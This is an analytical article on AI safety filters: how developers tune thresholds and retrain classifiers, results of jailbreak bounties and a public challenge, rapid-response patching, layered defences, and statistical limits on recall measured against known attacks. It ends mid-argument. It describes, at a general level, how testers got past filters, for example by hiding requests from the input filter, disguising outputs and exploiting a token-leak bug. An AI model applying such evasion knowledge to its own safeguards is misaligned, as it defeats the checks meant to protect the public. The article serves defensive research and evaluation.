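# Independent red-teaming of AI assistants with safety filters: what threshold tuning misses

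## How safety filters are tuned and tested

A safety filter is a classifier, separate from an AI assistant's main model, that scores requests or answers for harm and blocks those that score at or above a set threshold. Large developers run such filters around their most capable models, mostly to keep those models from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers adjust the threshold, or retrain the filter, as new attacks come in. In independent red-teaming, people or programs from outside the company attack the system to find its failures. Developers use these findings to tune their filters, so the two activities overlap a good deal. People disagree about how much tuning can achieve when the developer alone chooses the attacks to tune against.

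### One request through a filtered assistant

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant how the antidote to a nerve agent works. The question is harmless, but it is close to a subject the developer wants to restrict, and it has to pass several checks.

The input filter runs first and gives the prompt a score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the input filter built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This filter is a language model trained on synthetic examples, which another model writes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. If a pharmacist's question scores too high, the pharmacist gets a refusal or, on some products, an answer from a weaker model.

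If the question passes, the main model replies, though it may still refuse because its developer has trained it to turn down certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, explains that the company trains biology refusals separately from its filters so that the two are less likely to fail together. OpenAI also switches Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it rates as higher risk.

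An output filter scores the reply as the model produces it. After each token (a word or a piece of one), Sharma and colleagues' filter uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold at any point, the system cuts the answer off there, so a single spike can end a harmless answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained part of the successor system on scores averaged over neighbouring tokens, which reduces such spikes. They also had the filter score each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had obtained answers that looked innocent on their own.

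The system must also stop an answer once the filter flags it. During the red-teaming of the first Anthropic system, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report that seemed to defeat the filters relied on that error. The assistant leaked even though the filter worked, which is a good reason to test the whole assistant and not only the filter.

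Running a second language model over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so developers screen exchanges with a lighter check first. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). In a month of shadow deployment on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Because fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges was flagged for refusal, the first stage can use a very low threshold. OpenAI's version starts with a fast check of whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the reply with a written list of threats. For some higher-risk uses, a classifier on the model's activations can also pause the reply partway through while a separate check runs.

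Monitoring continues after the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blocked answer triggers automated review and, where needed, human review, and misuse can lead to suspension. Account-level review can catch a pattern that a filter on single messages would miss, such as a series of permissible questions that add up to a harmful project. But in the Astra card, OpenAI calls it a coarse tool that may flag valuable defensive work.

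### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A score has no effect until the developer picks a threshold, *t*. Two rates then describe the filter:

recall = harmful items scoring *t* or more ÷ all harmful items

false positive rate = harmless items scoring *t* or more ÷ all harmless items

Lowering *t* can never reduce recall or the false positive rate, since everything that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. If every harmful item scored higher than every harmless one, some threshold would give perfect recall with no false positives. In practice the scores overlap. A pharmacist's question about an antidote may well score higher than a carefully disguised question about the poison, and then no threshold can block the disguised question without also blocking the pharmacist's.

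Because harmful requests are rare, the choice is more lopsided than it appears from the two rates. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 (1%) | 39,996 (4%) |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 0.94% | 0.25% |

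Lowering the threshold catches four more harmful requests but adds about 30,000 refusals, or roughly 7,500 for each catch. Even at the higher threshold, 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Whether the four catches justify the extra refusals depends on what those four requests would have led to. Few people would accept that many refusals to stop rude jokes, but many would accept them to stop usable help with a pathogen, and statistics alone can't prove them wrong.

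Refusal rates vary widely between systems. The first prototype built by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, because the team had put robustness ahead of everything else. The later system refused 0.05%. These averages don't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in false positives more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a pharmacist should expect to be refused far more often than a novelist.

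SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both missed refusals and false refusals in OpenAI's models. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and 4.7% of the benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, were 66.2% and 1%. Recall was therefore almost 17 points higher for Astra, and the false positive rate was nearly five times as high. This is the usual trade-off when a threshold is made stricter, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of a threshold change, because the models differ and the test also counts replies that avoid the substance of the question as refusals.

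Filters that anyone can download differ even more. Young (2025) ran ten of them on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. A community version of LlamaGuard let through 88.1% of the harmful prompts and blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% and blocked 25.7%. The 12.5% probably understates how many harmful prompts the IBM filter missed, because Young also scored it correct on only 49.9% of them. Replies that gave no readable verdict may account for the rest.

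Nobody can fill in the invented table for a live product, because nobody has labelled the million requests. Developers instead measure the two rates on separate sets of data. They measure the false positive rate on ordinary conversations, which they treat as harmless because almost all of them are, and recall on a collection of attacks. A recall of 95% means that the filter caught 95% of the attacks in that collection. How far the figure carries over to other attacks is a statistical question, and much of the case against tuning depends on the answer.

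Developers can also block harmless requests on purpose. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer gives up in order to miss fewer harmful ones. With such a margin a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post on its Claude Fable 5 model, for which it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In a follow-up post Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

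- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which is everyday work for some security professionals;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

Anthropic intends to block everything in the top two categories. The margin covers a large part of the low-risk category and some benign requests. It also gives some protection against attacks, because a weak attack may obtain only content within the margin, which is probably harmless.

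A filter's false positive rate depends on which requests the developer's policy prohibits. For example, a penetration tester with a client's written permission may ask for an exploit and be blocked. The request is legitimate, but if the policy prohibits it, the refusal need not be counted as a false positive. Two developers can therefore report the same rate while blocking quite different numbers of honest users.

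### The internal loop

Developers tune a safety filter in a cycle. They collect attacks, test the filter on them and on ordinary traffic, move the threshold or retrain the filter, and test it again.

The attacks come from several sources. Sharma and colleagues used published techniques and their own red team's findings, and they prompted a language model with descriptions of known techniques to write new ones. They also held out 5,681 attacks built from techniques they had not used to vary the training data. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against each new system (regression testing) and tries systematic variations on them.

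For the threshold itself Sharma and colleagues used a search. Their system has an input filter and an output filter, and a block by either one stops the exchange, so the false positives of the two add up and the thresholds have to suit each other. The team tried combinations and kept the pair that blocked the most attacks in their collection within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges;
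- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat requests;
- at most 5 points of added false positives on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for catching needless refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues set a simpler target. They calibrated most of the filters they compared to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then measured which one stopped the most attacks. Holding the refusal rate fixed is the fairest way to rank filters, since a developer can reach any recall by refusing enough.

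People in the field often use "tuning" for three quite different changes. One is moving the threshold, which changes the cutoff but not the scores. A developer can do or undo this in minutes. But because the order of the scores stays the same, an attack that scores below a given harmless request will stay below it at every setting. The invented service still misses one harmful request at the lower threshold. If that request scores like the median harmless one, catching it means refusing half of all traffic. A class of harmful inputs that the filter scores much like harmless ones is a blind spot, and no threshold can remove it without refusing many harmless requests.

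Retraining changes the filter's scores. It can reduce both false alarms and misses at once, which moving the threshold cannot do, but it can also introduce errors on requests that the old filter handled well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one full retraining cycle. Fable 5 had launched with a filter that blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses, took comments from experts, prepared new training data, retrained the filter and checked it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic gave no figure for missed harmful requests, which are the more worrying error, and said only that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

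Developers add a rule by describing in words a kind of content that is now forbidden or allowed. With a trained filter like Anthropic's, a new line in the constitution has no effect until the developer generates new examples and retrains the filter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model for classifying content, instead takes the written policy as part of its input each time it classifies something. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* that this lets teams update their policies quickly. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* cautions that a dedicated trained filter may perform better on complex risks, and that a model that reasons through a policy takes too much time and computing to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model should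 assess, and sometimes runs that model alongside the conversation so that the user does not have to wait.

Developers tend to make several of these changes together, so no one can tell which one helped. After their prototype refused 44% of traffic, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content, recalibrated the thresholds, widened the training data and moved to a smaller underlying model. A later version for the same group of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the earlier red-teaming. A threshold change alone could not have improved both figures, so some of the gain must have come from the retraining. The team cautioned that no red-teamer had attacked the new version.

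### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets an assistant to give what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks yield a single answer that was barely worth blocking, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain that someone without training who wants to carry out a long technical process needs detailed help at many steps and can't check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to them. One that works nearly every time effectively removes the model's safeguards.

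Sources define a "universal" jailbreak differently, which matters when a developer announces that nobody has found one. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues speak of a majority. OpenAI counts jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The practical tests are stricter than these definitions. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about weapons and looked for a method that answered all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. One tester did find an attack that answered more than five of the eight, which is a majority. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a "high-risk vulnerability", and their claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds only if the attack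 must answer all eight questions.

Testing by a body other than the developer counts as third-party evaluation, whether or not the developer commissioned it. It comes in several kinds:

- A developer can commission testers before release, as OpenAI did for Astra with four private red-teaming organisations, which could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt.
- Government institutes test some systems, among them the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which attacked versions of Anthropic's filters.
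- In a bounty programme the developer pays for successful attacks, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through the HackerOne platform, offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all.
- Researchers also test without any commission, as Young did, though he left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.
- An auditor can work covertly, through ordinary accounts and without notice, to learn how the product treats a customer whom the developer has no reason to recognise as a tester.

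## The case for tuning and patching from inside

An outside tester who gets past a safety filter learns that one prompt worked. The developer can also see the score each filter gave the exchange, how far that score fell below the threshold, whether other accounts have sent anything similar, and how many ordinary users a stricter setting would have refused that day. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the month-long shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues used to check their refusal rate. A developer can also recheck old conversations with slower, better tools. Anthropic's safeguards plan pairs real-time filters with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks.

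Only the developer can repair the filter. The assistant runs on the developer's servers, so every user gets the repaired version at once. After outside researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Developers don't claim that their filters are unbreakable. Anthropic wrote in the same post that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model, but that its filters make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* sets a deliberately narrow goal for the stricter tier of safeguards that the company switched on in May 2025. They do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to make them harder to find,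 detect the ones that worked and keep improving the defences.

The reasoning behind this goal is that several layers of defense make misuse take more effort. Someone attempting a long weapons project needs many correct answers, and each has to get past the main model's own training, the filters and any later review. If an attacker must repeatedly beat every layer without the developer noticing, no single layer has to be close to perfect. Anthropic has published more evidence for this argument than any other developer, mostly about one family of filters.

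### Training a filter from a list of rules

Sharma and colleagues first tried the more obvious fix, fine-tuning the main model on attacks that had worked. In their preliminary experiments, what the model learned did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code. They then switched to separate filters, which a developer can replace without changing the assistant.

To make training data for these Constitutional Classifiers, the team uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with any request. The model writes queries for each category in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. The team then expands the set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds a pool of ordinary harmless material. To cover a new kind of harm, the team adds a category and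 runs the process again, without collecting examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues did this repeatedly during development as they noticed weaknesses.

Adding synthetic examples written from the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help a filter catch attacks because the developer sets the threshold by how many false positives it will accept. A filter that recognises ordinary chemistry more reliably can run at a lower threshold for the same number of false positives, so it catches more attacks. Larger filters and more training data also raised recall at a fixed false positive rate. A developer with money and computing power can therefore keep improving the filter without refusing more harmless requests.

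### The prototype and its bounty

The first serious test was the HackerOne bounty. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Over two months they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

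Testers sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best tester answered six across all their reports combined. The team's mean estimate of the effort was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), based partly on hours the testers reported themselves.

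The most successful attackers tended either to reword a question until it was nearly innocent or to draw out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. But the programme paid out at half detail, so attackers had little reason to look for a stronger attack once they had reached that level.

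The larger problem is the prototype's refusal rate of about 44%, which is far too high for a product. The bounty result therefore provides little evidence about how well a filter with an acceptable refusal rate would work.

### What the retuning gained

Anthropic then built two improved versions, which are easy to confuse because summaries tend to quote the better number from each.

| | Prototype | Retuned, same group of weapons | Retuned, chemical weapons only |
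|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | about 44% | about 1.74% | 0.38 points more than with no filters |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.5% of a sample from the bounty | fewer, on the same sample | 4.4% of about 10,000 synthetic attacks |
| People attacking it before publication | 183 active testers | none | none |

Compared like for like, the figure improved from 44% to 1.74%. The often-quoted increase of 0.38 percentage points is for a filter with a narrower job, and it was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Without filters, 86% of the synthetic attacks succeeded against that version's model. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant.

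The filters still hindered chemists more than other users. The chemical-weapons filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that some of them occurred because the filters interpreted advanced chemistry poorly. They also found that in 1.17% of attempts, the harmful part of the answer reached the user before the output filter stopped it.

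The retuning made an unusable filter usable and kept most of its resistance to automated attacks, including some built from techniques held back from training. That is a large gain, but the people who built the filter also assembled the attacks, and Anthropic opened the system to the public to test it against attacks by other people.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Two days in, it added prizes. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, it offered $10,000 to the first participant to clear every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000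 to the first to do it with a single universal one.

The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants cleared all eight levels, one of them a team of two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered a second jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to feed in parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, more than it had promised.

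Anthropic pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept setting them off and retrained the filters on what it found. Both points are fair, and the first probably matters a lot because trial and error depends on quick feedback.

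Still, a universal jailbreak defeated a filter within a week, though filters of that type had stopped over 95% of synthetic attacks. Bounty participants had spent a similar number of hours without finding one, but they were attacking a prototype that refused far more requests, and they had different questions and slower feedback, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the retuning.

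The challenge also exposes a gap in the argument that filters protect the public by making jailbreaks hard to find. Thousands of hours went into finding that one universal jailbreak, but its finder could have posted it in a minute, and others could then have used it with almost no effort. Once someone finds a jailbreak, the public is protected only if the finder keeps it private or the developer repairs the filter, so developers need to repair filters quickly as well as make them strong.

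### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept attacking the first design, and Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in it, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of these got answers to all eight, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

The weaknesses arose because the input filter judged only the prompt and the output filter judged only the answer. Attackers hid the harmful request from the first and disguised the reply from the second. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard set of science questions when asked normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. Developers can fairly count that loss as a disadvantage for the attacker. But because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce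 performance less.

They rebuilt the system in stages and ran a similar bounty on each version.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks answering all eight questions | Refusals on live traffic | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter judging prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
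| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% in computing overhead, compared with 23.7% for the retuned 2025 filters. The team achieved this along with a refusal rate of one in two thousand, which an outside group could hardly have done without access to the model's internals and live traffic.

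The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. If the final system had been as weak as the version before it, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it had been as weak as the first design, one or none would have turned up about 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, but each tester builds on earlier tries, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 1,736 hours of testing are good evidence that the final system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the version before it.

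The bounty found no attack that answered all eight questions in the third system, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row therefore depends on who tested the system. The final system also has a zero, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar effort by outside experts against it, so that result needs the same caution.

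### Accepting that attacks will get through

If attackers will always find a way past the defences, the developer can put its effort into repair. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) published an early statement of this idea in *Rapid Response*. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, and asked how much a developer could do after seeing just one successful attack.

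Their best method works as follows:

1. The developer spots a jailbreak that has succeeded.
2. A language model summarises how it works and writes up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the input filter on these, together with harmless queries.
4. The developer resets the threshold so that the filter refuses no more ordinary requests than before.

Because of the fourth step, the filter cannot improve simply by refusing more. Peng and colleagues tested the method on six families of attack and three models. With one example from each family, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of those attacks, which the filter had not been trained on, the factor was more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the team trained on the observed attacks alone,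 about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it used the full set. A cruder method, in which a model writes text-matching rules, also did well on attacks of the same form, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the altered ones.

This result is encouraging for developers because a patch based on one report can block many similar attacks. But the altered versions all came from the six families the filter had already been exposed to, so separate tests are needed to find out whether a patch also blocks attacks it was not built on.

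The method also depends on the developer being able to recognise a harmful answer after sending it, which the experiment assumed. An attack that also evades this later check never triggers the repair. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges and may be inadequate where a single answer can do great damage. They also warn that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks that avoid it.

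Rapid response also depends on people outside the company. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties and responsible disclosure so that developers learn of new jailbreaks early. They expect monitoring to work best when most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. A developer that discourages outside testing loses some of the reports it needs to fix jailbreaks.

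### When layers multiply protection

Sharma and colleagues compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an attack has to find a hole in every slice. How much this helps depends on whether the holes line up. For two filters where a block by either one stops the exchange:

share of attacks that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

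Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 5% of what the first let through, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one attack in 400. If they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 5%, and the second filter adds only its own false positives.

Real filters probably fall in between. If 1% of attacks lie in a blind spot common to both filters and the remaining misses are independent, the pair misses about 1.16% of attacks, more than four times the figure for full independence. A third filter with the same blind spot lowers the total only to about 1.01%, and adding more such filters cannot bring it below 1%.

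Developers can make two filters fail together less often than chance would predict by building each to cover the other's weakness. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to block requests for coded answers because the output filter might be unable to read them. In their sample of bounty attacks, 14% succeeded against the model's own training, 2% once they added the input filter, and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter stopped 75% of the attacks that the input filter missed, which is a clear benefit. But the team gives no figure for the output filter alone on that sample. If it would have stopped, say, 95% of those attacks by itself, stopping only 75% of the input filter's misses would mean that the two filters tend to fail together.

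Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between filters more directly by comparing how pairs of them ranked about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from most to least suspicious. Two language-model filters agreed with each other more than the larger one agreed with the probe.

Pairing the probe with the larger of the two language-model filters also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language-model filters with each other, and it used less compute. This is good evidence that layers of different kinds protect better than more layers of the same kind. It doesn't establish that the layers fail independently, because the team trained all three on the same kind of data. In this experiment, the probe was also trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

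In the two-stage successor system, an exchange that the probe lets through never reaches the larger filter, so a miss at the first stage is final and the two stages' misses add up instead of multiplying. If each stage independently misses 5% of attacks, the system misses 9.75%. The developer therefore has to set the first threshold low enough that the probe lets through almost no attacks. For the earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming collections, which is safe to the extent that new attacks resemble those.

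Sharma and colleagues' estimate of the real-world benefit also depends mostly on assuming independence. They imagine a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step works 95% of the time, so the project succeeds about 7.7% of the time. With the filters, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise gets a half-detailed one, which works half the time. Each step then works 77% of the time, and the project succeeds about twice in a million attempts. Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at about five orders of magnitude and stress that the calculation is only illustrative.

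The model assumes that each step is a fresh attempt to get past the filters, but a universal jailbreak gets the attacker past them at every step. If one attacker in 1,000 has such a jailbreak, the average chance of success rises from about 2 in a million to about 79 in a million, and that one attacker accounts for roughly 97% of it. Finding the universal jailbreak first, or shortening the time it works, would therefore lower the average much more than blocking a few more of everyone else's requests, which would barely change it.

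## The case that tuning fits the filter to known attacks

Most of the figures in the developers' favour measure recall on attacks the developers already had. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how models behave when someone tries to make them fail, have distrusted such figures since the late 2010s because they repeatedly saw defences do well in their builders' tests and fail soon afterwards. They argue that tuning fits a filter to the attacks in the developer's collection, so the measured recall overstates the protection.

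This is usually called overfitting, which means doing well on the cases used for tuning and worse on new ones. The term covers two failures with different causes. Suppose a developer has spent a year tuning a filter against the same 200 attacks. The filter may do worse on 200 fresh attacks of the same kinds because of test-set reuse, where many tuning decisions depended on chance features of the original sample. Or the filter may do just as well on fresh attacks of the same kinds, while attackers have switched to a kind that the collection doesn't contain. A fresh sample fixes the reuse problem and is fairly easy to produce, since a language model can write variations on a known attack. It doesn't help with changed attacks unless somebody finds the new kind first.

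### What one set of test attacks can guarantee

When a finished filter is tested on 200 attacks that played no part in its training, its measured recall is the share of those 200 it catches, and its true recall is the share it would catch of all attacks of the same kind. A developer who tunes the threshold compares the measured recall at many settings and picks one that looks good, perhaps because it happens to lie just below a cluster of attack scores. This selection inflates the measured recall, and statisticians have known since the 1950s roughly how large the inflation can be.

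The result is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It concerns the curve that gives, for each score, the share of attacks scoring no higher. Recall at a threshold is one minus the share scoring below it, so any error in recall is an error in that curve. The inequality limits the largest gap between the measured curve and the true one, wherever the gap occurs. In the two-sided form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses to draw a band around an estimated curve, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for *n* independent test attacks:

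largest error in measured recall at any threshold ≤ √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With *n* = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(ln(40)/400) ≈ 0.096. So, with 95% confidence, the measured recall is within 9.6 percentage points of the true recall at every threshold simultaneously. The number of thresholds doesn't appear in the formula, so the margin stays the same however many the developer tries.

Halving the error in this guarantee takes four times as many attacks, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400. The guarantee is also looser than necessary at high recall, where developers hope to operate. In *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Reeve (2024) proved a version that adapts to the part of the curve in question. With 200 attacks, it limits the overstatement to about 3.3 points across all thresholds where the true recall is at least 95%, compared with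 8.7 for the general one-sided bound. This helps only if the filter's true recall is that high, which is what the developer wanted to find out, but Reeve also gives a somewhat looser version based on the measured recall.

All of this assumes that the test attacks are independent, but they seldom are. If the 200 attacks are ten variations on each of 20 techniques, and the variations on a technique tend to succeed or fail together, the collection carries little more information than 20 attacks, for which the bound is 30 points. The same doubt applies to the 5,681 attacks that Sharma and colleagues held out. If independent, they would give a bound of 1.8 points, but they came from a limited list of techniques. The number of techniques is probably a better guide to the strength of such a test than the number of prompts.

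### Choosing among many filters

A retrained filter gives different scores, so it has its own curve and its own chance of looking better than it is. Suppose the developer prepares 50 filters before seeing any test result and then tests them all. To be 95% sure that none of the 50 curves is badly wrong, one allows each a fiftieth of the 5% risk, and the bound becomes:

√(ln(2 · 50/δ) ÷ 2*n*) = 13.8 points for *n* = 200 and δ = 0.05

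*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the corresponding bound for any number of classifiers fixed in advance. The bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, so choosing among 5,000 filters instead of 50 raises the bound to just 17.5 points. It also covers a search over pairs of thresholds, like the one Sharma and colleagues ran for their input and output filters. With 100 possible settings for each threshold, there are 10,000 combinations, and the bound is 18 points on 200 attacks or 3.4 points on 5,681 independent ones.

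Real tuning breaks the condition that the filter be fixed in advance. A developer tests a filter, uses what it missed to build the next one, and tests that on the same attacks. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explained in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), each step might be sound on fresh data, but the second filter depends on the test attacks through the result of the first test, so they are no longer an independent sample for that filter.

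One of their methods measures the damage by counting the filters the developer could have built next. If everything the developer has learned from the test set fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2 to the power *b* such filters, and the bound has to cover all of them. The table applies this to a developer who follows a fixed procedure and builds 50 filters, with 200 independent test attacks and 95% confidence.

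| What the developer learns from each test before building the next filter | Bound on the error in recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all 50 filters exist in advance | 13.8 points |
| Whether the new filter beat the best so far, with at most three doing so | 20 points |
| Whether the new filter beat the best so far, any number of times | 31 points |
| The exact number of attacks blocked | 81 points |

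An 81-point bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. Filter teams also see more than the score, because they read the attacks that got through, and in that case this method gives no useful bound. These worst cases limit what a developer can claim from the test, but the actual error may be far smaller.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this error by simulating an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 measurements of pure noise and a label set by coin toss, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. The analyst kept the measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, then built a classifier from a vote of the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set. It scored over 63% on the test set because the analyst had used that set both to choose the measurements and to grade the result. A filter team does much the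 same if it keeps the rules and training examples that help on its attack collection and then reports recall on that collection.

Some remedies don't need a new test set each time. Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm between the analyst and the test data. If the training and test results roughly agree, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the analyst gets the test result with random noise added. In the simulation, the algorithm stopped the false gain, and in a second run with 20 informative measurements, the analyst still found a good classifier.

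Blum and Hardt's Ladder does something similar for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit entries repeatedly and see a public score each time. On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant who exploits those scores can create an error that grows with the square root of the number of entries. The Ladder publishes a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows very slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of entries.

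Blum and Hardt found almost no overfitting to correct in a real contest on the competition site Kaggle. Two hundred teams had made 1,785 usable entries, scored publicly on 3,600 photographs. The leading entries did slightly better on the 8,400 photographs held back than on the public ones, whereas overfitting would have made them do worse, and the difference was within random variation. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who ask only whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their last are already roughly following the Ladder. Reusing test data can do great damage in theory and in a simulation designed to show it, but it did no detectable damage in this contest, which had real prizes.

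### When the attacks change

The bounds above compare a sample of attacks with the population it came from, so they don't apply if attackers switch to attacks from a different population.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at which the filter blocks 198 of 200 known attacks, a measured recall of 99%, and refuses 0.5% of harmless requests. Assume too that the attacks are independent, that nobody has reused them, and that the true recall on attacks of these kinds is also 99%, although the previous sections put all three in doubt. Now someone finds a complete blind spot, a new family of attacks whose scores have the same distribution as those of harmless requests. At any threshold, the filter blocks the same share of the new family as of harmless requests, which is 0.5% at the current setting.

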